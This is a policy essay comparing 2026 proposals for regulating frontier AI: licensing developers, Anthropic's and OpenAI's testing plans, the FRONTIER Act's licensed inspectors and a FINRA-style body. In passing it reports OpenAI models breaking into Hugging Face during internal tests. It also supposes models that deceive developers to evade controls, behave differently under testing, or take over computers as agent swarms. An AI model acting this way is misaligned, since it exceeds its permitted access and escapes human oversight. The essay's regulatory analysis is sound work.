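The first argument for licensing is that some harms from AI cannot be undone. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, withdrawing the model will not stop the disease. Dangerous weights cannot be recalled once they are published, and they can leak quickly. Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites, according to Anderljung and colleagues. Governments usually correct regulations after an accident, which works only if society can survive the first accident and repair the damage.

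This is a strong argument against publishing the weights of a dangerous model without review. It is weaker for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can offer it to a small group, see what goes wrong and switch it off. Anderljung and colleagues noted that releasing models to some users first had been one of the main ways to discover what they could do. An agency that forbade small trials might therefore learn less about a model before approving it for everyone.

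Delay can also cause deaths, for instance by slowing medical research. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths, so a review that would catch such a model half the time saves 50 lives on average. The review is worthwhile only if the delay causes fewer than 50 deaths. If the disaster could kill a billion people, the same review saves 50,000 lives on average, but only 1,000 if inspectors would catch just one dangerous model in a hundred. Two people who agree that AI might cause a catastrophe can therefore still disagree about licensing, because one of them doubts that the agency would recognize a dangerous model.

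Supporters also distrust the developers' incentives. A company collects the revenue from an early release but would bear only a fraction of the harm from a catastrophe, and it worries that a competitor will release first. ARI found that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years, and that no outside standard had prevented this. In its filing to sell shares to the public, which Kornbluh quotes, Anthropic warned that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Lawyers put such warnings in filings to protect companies from shareholder lawsuits, so the sentence reveals little about Anthropic's plans, but federal law does allow a company to deploy such models.

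Bad incentives are a reason for binding rules, but those rules do not have to include licensing. The government could set standards, send inspectors and fine violators, as it does in many industries where companies need no permission to sell a product. Supporters of licensing have to explain why penalties after the fact would not be enough.

Supporters' best argument for requiring licenses as well as allowing lawsuits is that the worst harms could exceed what a company is able to pay. Hawley argued at the hearings for letting injured people sue, and his framework with Blumenthal would have included both measures. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. Kornbluh puts Anthropic's value at its public offering at $1.5 trillion. If a company of that size caused a comparable pandemic, its victims would recover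 less than a tenth of their losses even if they took everything it owned. An executive who considered only the company's possible losses would therefore count less than a tenth of the harm.

Victims who sue the developer might not win. They would have to prove that the harm would not have occurred without the model, even though the attacker also used textbooks, search engines and perhaps other models. The developer would reply that the attacker committed the crime. A company that deliberately built a system for designing poisons would have a poor defense, but the developer of a general-purpose model can point to millions of harmless uses.

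Lawsuits work better for smaller and more frequent harms, where courts can trace the cause and the company can pay. There are also other alternatives to licensing. An agency can fine a company for careless testing before anyone gets hurt, and Sunstein's commission could order a dangerous model off the market in an emergency. The weaknesses of lawsuits therefore support giving the government some power to act early, and inspectors with the authority to halt a release might provide it.

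### Who has to prove what

Licensing differs from inspections and emergency powers by placing the burden of proof on the developer. A model stays off the market until its developer persuades the agency that it meets the safety standard. To issue an emergency order, by contrast, an agency must gather evidence of a threat and be ready to defend the order in court, and customers can keep using the model in the meantime. The evidence about a new frontier model will usually be unclear, so the burden of proof may decide more cases than the safety standard itself.

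There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. It has the weights, the training records and the engineers who know the model best, and it chose to create the risk. Where the burden falls also affects how hard a company looks for problems. If the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, a developer gains by skipping tests that might produce bad news. Making the developer prove safety changes that incentive, because a missing test then counts against its application.

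Parts of this idea have support beyond advocates of licensing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation as a requirement for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The company hopes these documents will eventually amount to safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear engineering. Senators were then debating whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That power would make developers produce evidence but would not keep a model off the market while officials reviewed it.

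A developer may be unable to prove that its model is safe even when it is. OpenAI conceded that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Anderljung and colleagues warned that models sometimes behave differently in tests than in real use. An agency that insisted on proof might approve nothing for years. If it accepted whatever evidence companies could provide, it would end up approving their procedures, as it would under the Blumenthal–Hawley outline.

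Some supporters think that if nobody can show a model is safe, nobody should release it. This position is consistent, but it amounts to a pause on frontier AI until researchers learn how to show that a model is safe, which a senator who votes for an "FAA for AI" may not intend. Licensing would also burden new companies most, because they have fewer people to prepare an application. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies for smaller developers and warned that regulation could strengthen the leading companies.

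### Taking a license away

A license also gives the agency leverage over the company after approval. The fine in S. 2938 starts at $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which a company worth more than a trillion dollars could treat as a business expense. Losing the right to operate would be far worse, and the agency could use that threat to make the company report incidents, allow inspections and fix problems promptly, as bank regulators do.

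The threat to revoke a model's license is less credible once hospitals, banks and government offices depend on the model, since they would lose access too. The FAA has the same problem with airliners and usually orders a repair instead. An AI agency would need similar intermediate measures, such as limiting a model to approved users or requiring the developer to disable one of its tools.

A licensing power strong enough to discipline a trillion-dollar company is also open to abuse. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that President Trump has already taken control of model releases through what amounts to licensing, without a law from Congress. A statute could limit the power by setting the grounds for revocation and giving the developer a right to appeal. The law that governs the FAA includes both protections, even for emergency orders, but the Blumenthal–Hawley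 outline and Microsoft's licensing plan include neither.

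## The case for testing models and blocking those that fail

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that proposed giving the government power to block AI models without licensing the companies that make them. Developers could train models without permission, but outside experts would test the most powerful ones, and the government could stop or reverse a release if a model proved too dangerous. Amodei named the FAA as the kind of agency to copy. Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay, the Advanced AI Framework, which is more detailed and in important places milder. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had published a plan that would make government testing compulsory but leave release decisions to developers.

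### Why Amodei moved beyond disclosure

Anthropic had until then supported disclosure laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei wrote, the company could see that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real risks. Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy had gone wrong in this way more than once. Requirements that hardly mattered could take up 95% of the compliance work, while the policy left out some of the biggest risks. Amending a statute is much harder than rewriting a company policy. For the same reason, Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

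Disclosure was meant to provide evidence for a better-targeted law. Amodei thought the time for that law had come because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage frontier models could do to computer security. He wrote that biological dangers might soon follow, and that dangers from AI systems acting on their own might come not long after. He also thought the government's first steps, including President Trump's executive order that month, were at least a year behind the technology.

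His argument works best for cyberattacks, the one danger he described as already present. In July 2023 he said the danger from biological weapons was two or three years away, and three years later he still placed it in the near future. By his own reasoning, a rule written before a risk is clear is likely to fail to address it. But if lawmakers waited for a biological attack to show them what to regulate, they would get a better law only after great harm.

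Amodei compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy depends on but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. Federal regulators must approve a new drug or airliner before it goes into service, but carmakers certify for themselves that their new cars meet federal safety standards. The government then investigates defects and can order recalls. All three examples support safety rules and a power to withdraw dangerous products, but the car is not a precedent for requiring approval before sale.

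Amodei did not expect the comparison with airplanes to hold forever. The most powerful systems might, perhaps soon, look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity as a whole, and would then need stricter rules than he was proposing. His example was severe biological risk, which may be much harder to manage than hacking because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. He left those rules for later because he thought lawmakers should design policy for the dangers emerging now. Regulators can learn from crashes only if society survives the first one, so on Amodei's account the FAA is a model for one stage of AI, which may be short.

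### What Anthropic would require of developers

In the Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed to regulate a company only if it develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold matches the EU's and is a tenth of the one in SB 53, so which companies are covered depends largely on the financial tests. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a $900 million research budget could train a model with 10^26 FLOP and have no duties under the framework. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes a later warning from Amodei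 that the defection of one company would be enough to put the public at risk. That company could be one that the financial tests exempt.

The framework covers four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. For example, a model could do AI research well enough to produce a successor with untested hacking skills. The list leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons, which OpenAI's plan includes. It also leaves out ordinary explosives, so the bombing plans that congressional investigators got from chatbots in November would not have given the agency a reason to act. But an agency confined to four catastrophic risks has less excuse to block a model for its politics.

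Developers would test their own models and publish the results. Each would write a safety framework and certify to the agency every year that it had complied. When a developer released a model that was materially more capable than its earlier ones in one of the four areas, or that had materially weaker safeguards, it would publish a system card describing the model's test results and limitations. Every six months it would publish a risk report on all the models it offers to customers and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. The report would describe how the models might contribute to a catastrophe, what safeguards the developer had and how much risk remained. Developers could redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but an outsider should still be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk.

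Anthropic's framework would give a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which it defines narrowly. The definition covers stolen or sabotaged model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face a month after the framework came out, and nobody was hurt. Whether OpenAI would have had to report the break-in might depend on whether the models' methods counted as deceiving the company. Airlines have to report a failure of an airplane's flight controls even if the plane lands safely.

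Each developer would also have to start engaging an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company within six months after the law is enacted. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, access to the most capable models and answers to reasonable questions. It would then publish a review of the report, including any disagreement with the developer about the level of risk. Anthropic expects companies to shop around for lenient evaluators, so it suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. A government agency might eventually take over the job.

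A developer can release a new model before any of this happens. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which may be months old. Boeing could not have delivered the 787 to airlines based on a report that outsiders would check later.

### When the agency could step in

Anthropic recommends some enforcement powers outright, including a ban on misleading statements, protection for whistleblowers, and fines that rise with repeated violations and a company's global revenue. It proposes the power to block models more tentatively, listing it under "possible approaches". Under this approach, an agency would review system cards, risk reports and evaluations, and could act if it found one of four violations.

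| Violation | A hypothetical case |
|---|---|
| The developer has not completed and published the required system cards, risk reports or evaluations | A company releases a much stronger model without a system card |
| The evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest | The lead reviewer owns shares in the company |
| The evaluator had too little time or access | The company allows two days with a weaker version of the model |
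| The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe in one of the four areas, even with safeguards in place | The evaluator gets past the safeguards and obtains working instructions for making a pathogen |

The first three concern procedure, and only the last concerns how dangerous the models are. Even in that case, one of Anthropic's suggested safeguards against overreach would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk. Suppose intelligence officers learned that terrorists were using a model to design a pathogen, a danger that neither the developer nor the evaluator had found. The agency would have to argue that the evaluation was inadequate or wait for a new one. The FAA, by contrast, grounded the 787 on its own finding.

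The fourth violation also gives a developer a reason to understate danger, because it could lose the right to release its next model if it reports risks candidly. Honest reporting would therefore depend on the evaluator's published review and the ban on misleading statements.

The agency could fine a developer for a violation or bar it from deploying further covered models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could make the developer restrict a model already in use. Otherwise, the company might keep selling the model that caused the problem, since the ban applies only to "further" models. The agency might catch a dangerous model before its release if the developer was already using it internally and had covered it in a risk report. But these powers are mostly closer to the American system for cars than to the one for airplanes.

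Anthropic's other proposed safeguards would slow the agency further. Lawmakers could require the agency to sue for every remedy instead of imposing one itself, with a fast track or a temporary order if a catastrophe was imminent. They could also require it to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and give developers an expedited appeal to the courts. Anyone who fears that a president would punish a disfavored company will want most of these protections, but they would also give a reckless company more time before it could be stopped.

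Amodei's essay takes a firmer position, that a model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if it does not meet high standards of safety. In the framework, Anthropic tells lawmakers that they can combine the remedies and safeguards as they choose, and could regulate more lightly at first while independent evaluators gain experience. Congress could follow that advice and still give the agency no power stronger than seeking fines in court. There is a reasonable argument for starting lightly, since Anthropic admits that a mature body of evaluators does not yet exist, and blocking a model because of bad tests would be arbitrary. But a law with only fines could not stop a developer that was willing to pay them.

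### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require developers to submit the most capable models for government testing before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already evaluates models companies volunteer, would examine each model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release. If CAISI missed its legal deadline for any reason, including a staff shortage, the developer could release the model without penalty. Under Anthropic's framework, by contrast, an unfinished evaluation would be a violation.

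The requirement would begin only after CAISI had built enough expertise. Congress would first make the office permanent and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. Independent auditors would also check every large developer once a year. Federal agencies could use a frontier model only if it had been through a recognized evaluation, so developers that wanted government contracts would have a reason to cooperate.

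OpenAI argues that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". It also wants developers to be able to release models in stages and learn from each stage. Another argument for its plan is that tests of frontier models are unreliable, and a false alarm does less damage if the evaluator can only publish its findings, not block the release. Withholding a veto also prevents a government from using it against a company it dislikes. Such misuse is a practical concern, since ARI (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria.

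Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would be an investigator like the NTSB. The NTSB's recommendations are influential partly because the FAA can turn them into orders, and the plan includes no agency with that power.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, concluded that the plan's "mandatory" evaluations would be close to "advisory". Publicity might restrain a developer before a release and lawsuits might punish it afterward, but neither would undo a catastrophe. Khan also objected to letting models through when CAISI missed a deadline, because this would happen just when CAISI was busiest. Suppose five developers each submit four models a year, and each evaluation occupies a team for six weeks. Three teams could test all 20 models, but two could finish only about 17, and the other three models would be released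 without a completed evaluation. Khan proposed matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations, or giving it a limited extension when it ran late. Either would help CAISI when it was overworked, but a developer could still release a model the day after reading a damning report.

The companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks once the federal system is in place. Khan worries that Congress could displace SB 53 as soon as it passed a law, while CAISI might need years to develop its tests. Anthropic would leave state laws alone unless Congress enacted rules at least as strong as the strongest in its framework. In November, Amodei still wanted a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling," according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

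### How much a veto would add

A developer that received a bad report from CAISI would often fix the problem, if only because its customers and lawyers would read the report. The veto matters when a developer would go ahead anyway, perhaps because a competitor was about to release. Suppose that over some years evaluators correctly identify ten dangerous models, and publicity alone persuades the developers to hold back nine. A veto would stop the tenth, but if evaluators also raised 20 false alarms, it might delay 20 harmless models as well. Those delays would be worth accepting if the tenth model could start a pandemic, but not if it could only cause expensive hacking. OpenAI's plan leaves the developer to decide which alarms are false. The developer knows the model best, but it also has the most to gain from dismissing an alarm.

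Both companies had a commercial interest in the rules they proposed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company can afford evaluations more easily than a challenger that has just crossed the thresholds. OpenAI would keep control of its own releases and follow one federal law instead of several state laws.

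Voluntary testing is weak because companies can refuse it. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Amodei's proposal and OpenAI's would both make testing mandatory in the United States.

Neither June plan would have required outside clearance for the internal tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. That incident helped change Amodei's mind about how much regulation was necessary. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents might take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was also alarmed that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

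By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was calling for laws that would place evaluators inside each developer and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using a new one internally, and the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases, as Stanton reported. His proposal goes beyond the bill Anthropic circulated in Congress in October and is closer to nuclear regulation than to the FAA's approval of a finished design. Amodei still did not propose requiring developers to have a license.

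In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Dario Amodei's ideas as going far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. His November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). But OpenAI was moving in the same direction. On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* would require developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The company's June plan did not set this condition for any release.

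## The case for licensing the inspectors instead

Congress could license the people who inspect AI developers instead of the developers themselves. The main bill that would do this is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026 (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would require the largest developers to hire a federally licensed private inspector, and would let the commerce secretary stop a model in an emergency.

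### The theory of regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a similar arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). The government would set the required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents. Private regulators, some of them run for profit, would decide how to achieve those outcomes and sell their services to AI companies, which would have to hire one. A private regulator could write rules for its clients, monitor them and penalize violations. The government would license several of these regulators and check whether each one achieved the required outcomes.

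Companies would be tempted to hire the most lenient regulator. Clark and Hadfield answer that regulators would compete on price and speed but not on quality, since one that missed the government's targets could lose its license. Regulators would therefore have a reason to invent less burdensome ways of making AI equally safe.

Licensing inspectors works only if the government can tell which of them are failing. With driverless cars it could count injuries per million miles, but catastrophes are too rare to count. If an inspector's clients had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the inspector would still have an 82% chance of a perfect record after a decade. Hadfield and Clark acknowledged in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that their model would not work in all circumstances. For catastrophic risks, the government would have to judge inspectors mostly by their methods.

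*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on their theory and is more optimistic. It argues that AI agents may let a small team do far more oversight than it could today, and that competition between private bodies would help people discover how best to use the agents.

### Who the FRONTIER Act covers

Obernolte and Trahan first published their plan in June 2026 in a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also covered subjects such as workforce development and AI literacy. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of big technology companies,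 complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling."

The July bill is narrower. It would override state rules on developers' safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, but without the three-year limit. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such laws.

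The text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of its release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
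| Large frontier developer | Those that over three years also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly outside audit; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Those that over three years had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

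*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts roughly five companies in the top tier. Its author had complained that the June draft used revenue alone to decide which developers to cover, so a rich laboratory with nothing to sell could train frontier models and have no obligations. He called this the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder whose start-up raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The July bill closes only part of the loophole. Such a company would have to report incidents and publish reports on the models it released, but it would not need a safety framework, an audit or an inspector while its revenue stayed below $50 million, however much it spent.

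The Commerce Department could raise all these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, only Congress could bring it under the law.

The bill's incident reporting rules are stricter than those in Anthropic's June framework. The deadline is shorter, and any loss of control over a frontier model must be reported, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would very likely have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours of learning about it.

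### No approval before release

Under section 4, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licensing requirement, but the department has no power to reject a company because its models are dangerous. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The company files it every year and pays a fee. The fine for failing to file is $10,000 a day.

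Section 4 also requires a report on each new model, including the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the model's release, so a developer could publish both at the same time.

Under section 5, an IVO would continuously assess a very large developer's safety practices, including its internal use of models, and report at least every six months. It would not have to approve each model. If it found a serious weakness, it would recommend corrective actions. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the IVO would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The Commerce Department would receive the opinion, and the public would see a redacted copy of the IVO's report. But the bill would not require the developer to fix the weakness, and the developer could keep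 releasing models throughout.

Developers would not need anyone's approval before a release. A company could go ahead even if the authority never responded, so for developers the bill belongs with audit and disclosure laws. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* criticizes the proposals on offer for not requiring a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and the same criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act. It would require an inspector to judge whether the practices are adequate, but the developer would decide what to do about the findings.

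One indirect restraint is that a large developer has to follow its own published framework, including its procedure for deciding whether to release a model. If it ignored that procedure, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to $1 million a day and a court injunction. The department would also set minimum requirements for these frameworks, and strict requirements might stop some releases.

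### Getting and losing an inspector's license

A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, would license the IVOs. An applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and other methods, how it would prescribe corrective action and keep up with the technology, and its staff's qualifications. Before granting a license, the under secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate.

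Licensing inspectors would spare the government much of the work of testing, but officials would still need to understand the science, because they cannot judge a testing plan unless they can tell a good test of a frontier model from a bad one. The bill provides for panels of experts to advise the government.

The under secretary would have to revoke a license if the IVO misled the government, departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. An IVO would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. This exception would give an IVO a reason to report every weakness it found, even if the client didn't want to hear it. The under secretary could also order another assessment at any time to check an IVO's work.

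Inspectors would apply a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberweapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting on its own, or a model evading human control.

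Read literally, the definition allows a very dangerous model if its benefits are large enough. Suppose a model produces $300 billion in benefits a year and has a one-in-ten chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $2 trillion. The average annual loss is $200 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model passes. Boeing had to comply with each safety rule to get a type certificate for the 787, and could not instead show that the benefits of air travel outweighed the harm from expected crashes. The FDA does weigh a drug's benefits against its risks, but both fall mostly on patients who can decline the drug, whereas a model could help start a pandemic that kills people who never used it.

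### The emergency stop

If an IVO concluded that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could also act without a referral, and could act against any frontier developer, including one too small to need an IVO. The secretary's order could suspend or restrict a model's training, internal use or release. It would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

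The secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would last up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within the first ten days, and the department would have to hold it and reach a decision within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. If the developer applied on the tenth day and the department took all 30 days, the secretary would have five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed.

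A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it repeatedly, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts. The penalty for violating either kind of order is up to $10 million a day, and willful violators can go to prison for up to ten years, which would deter executives of the richest companies more than the fine.

The bill leaves unclear how much danger the secretary would have to show. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is only a possibility, the phrase could cover any model that now creates a material chance of disaster, even if no attack is under way. A court might instead decide that "imminent" means the disaster itself must be close. The secretary could act soon after a worrying test result under the first reading, but perhaps only when someone was already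 using the model to build a weapon under the second.

The FAA's power to ground aircraft is broader. An airworthiness directive can address a defect that threatens only the pilot of a small plane, and it stays in force until the FAA changes it. The FAA grounded the 787 on January 16, 2013 and settled on a fix in April. A provisional AI order issued on the same date would have lapsed on March 2, and the secretary would have needed a final order to keep the model out of use. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes. Keeping an AI model out of use for that long would take a provisional order, a final order and six renewals.

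These expiry dates protect developers from an official who blocks a model and then forgets about it or holds a grudge, but the bill gives developers less protection at the start. A developer's first hearing would be inside the Commerce Department, which issued the order, whereas the holder of an FAA certificate can contest an emergency order before the NTSB. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional questions unless the secretary later issued a final one. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

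The larger difference is that the FAA examined the 787 before any airline flew it, whereas under the FRONTIER Act, customers might be using a model before a licensed inspector had examined it. An emergency order also could not recall published weights.

### A self-regulator on the model of FINRA

Nine days before the FRONTIER Act, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single inspection body for the whole industry. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it. According to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026), Hassabis wanted a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. Independent technical experts would run the reviews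 with money and computing power from the industry, and develop tests with federal agencies and the national laboratories. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk praised the idea, according to Yang's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped write a proposal for an industry-funded regulator answerable to the SEC. The proposal followed complaints from AI companies about erratic federal intervention. In June, Yang recounted, export controls had forced Anthropic to take two models offline temporarily, and OpenAI had made major changes to a model at the government's request. It was not clear which evaluations the new body would carry out or what the SEC would do.

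If there were only one inspector, developers could not choose a more lenient one. But brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, and FINRA can expel them. A faithful copy of FINRA for AI would therefore be a licensing agency for developers, run with the industry's money and advice. If membership were voluntary, or the body could only publish its opinions, it would be much weaker than FINRA.

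Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy discussed how to design such a body in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. According to a summary by the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), they thought industry funding would create the same conflict of interest as letting companies evaluate themselves. They also noted that an examiner who finds that a model can defeat a widely used defense has learned something valuable to foreign spies, a problem brokerage inspectors don't have. The body would therefore need a way to handle classified information from its first day. They recommended separating the writing of standards from evaluation, and monitoring models continuously instead of certifying them once.

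Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argued that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. FINRA does not replace the SEC, which can investigate and punish brokerage firms directly. An AI version of FINRA would need a public agency with enough expertise to overrule it, and the SEC has little experience with dangerous AI models.

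### Anthropic's draft without licenses

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

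Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary can stop a model first and defend the decision afterward. The draft would require the government to defend the decision before stopping the model. Anthropic's June framework had already offered lawmakers this option, which is slower but protects against a hostile administration.

Without licenses, evaluators could start work without waiting for a government department to approve their methods. But the government would lose its main way to discipline evaluators in a regulatory market, which is to put bad ones out of business. Evaluators would have to rely on their reputations, and a company that wanted a favorable report might not mind hiring one with a poor reputation.

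### Whether there would be enough good inspectors

ARI objects to relying on private inspectors mainly because the market for them does not exist yet. It wants the government to do the inspecting at first and hand the work over gradually if a healthy private market develops. Even then, the government would approve the private inspectors and keep the authority to act when they failed.

The FRONTIER Act's own timetable supports this objection. The department would have 180 days to write its licensing rules. Once it had licensed an IVO with room for a client, developers would have up to a year to hire one, and the first report could come six months after that. If licensing that IVO took another six months after the rules were written, the wait from enactment to the first report would be about two and a half years. The secretary could use the emergency power from the start, but for most of that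 time would have to rely on developers' own reports, ordinary audits and whatever the government could find out itself.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends the bill because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, similarly argues that Congress would set one public standard and competing organizations could keep improving their methods for checking compliance with it. This argument works well against having Congress write the tests itself, but less well against ARI's position, since a government laboratory can change its tests too. A better reply to ARI is that the government lacks inspectors. OpenAI's June plan put off compulsory federal testing for that reason, and private firms can usually hire engineers faster and pay them more.

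The inspectors' independence is a harder problem. An IVO has to be independent of the AI industry, but the bill requires only the five or so companies in the top tier to hire one. An IVO with two of them as clients could lose half its income by offending one. The bill lets each developer choose its IVO and leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to the department.

Credit rating agencies had a similar arrangement before the financial crisis of 2008. The SEC recognized them, and the banks whose securities they rated chose and paid them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Boeing's use of its own employees as certifiers raised the same question of whose interests an inspector serves. An IVO would have more to fear from a bad judgment than the rating agencies did, because the under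 secretary would have to revoke its license. But that threat would be weaker if there were only two or three IVOs and the department could not do without one. The bill would also shield IVOs from most lawsuits, so the license would be the main restraint on them.

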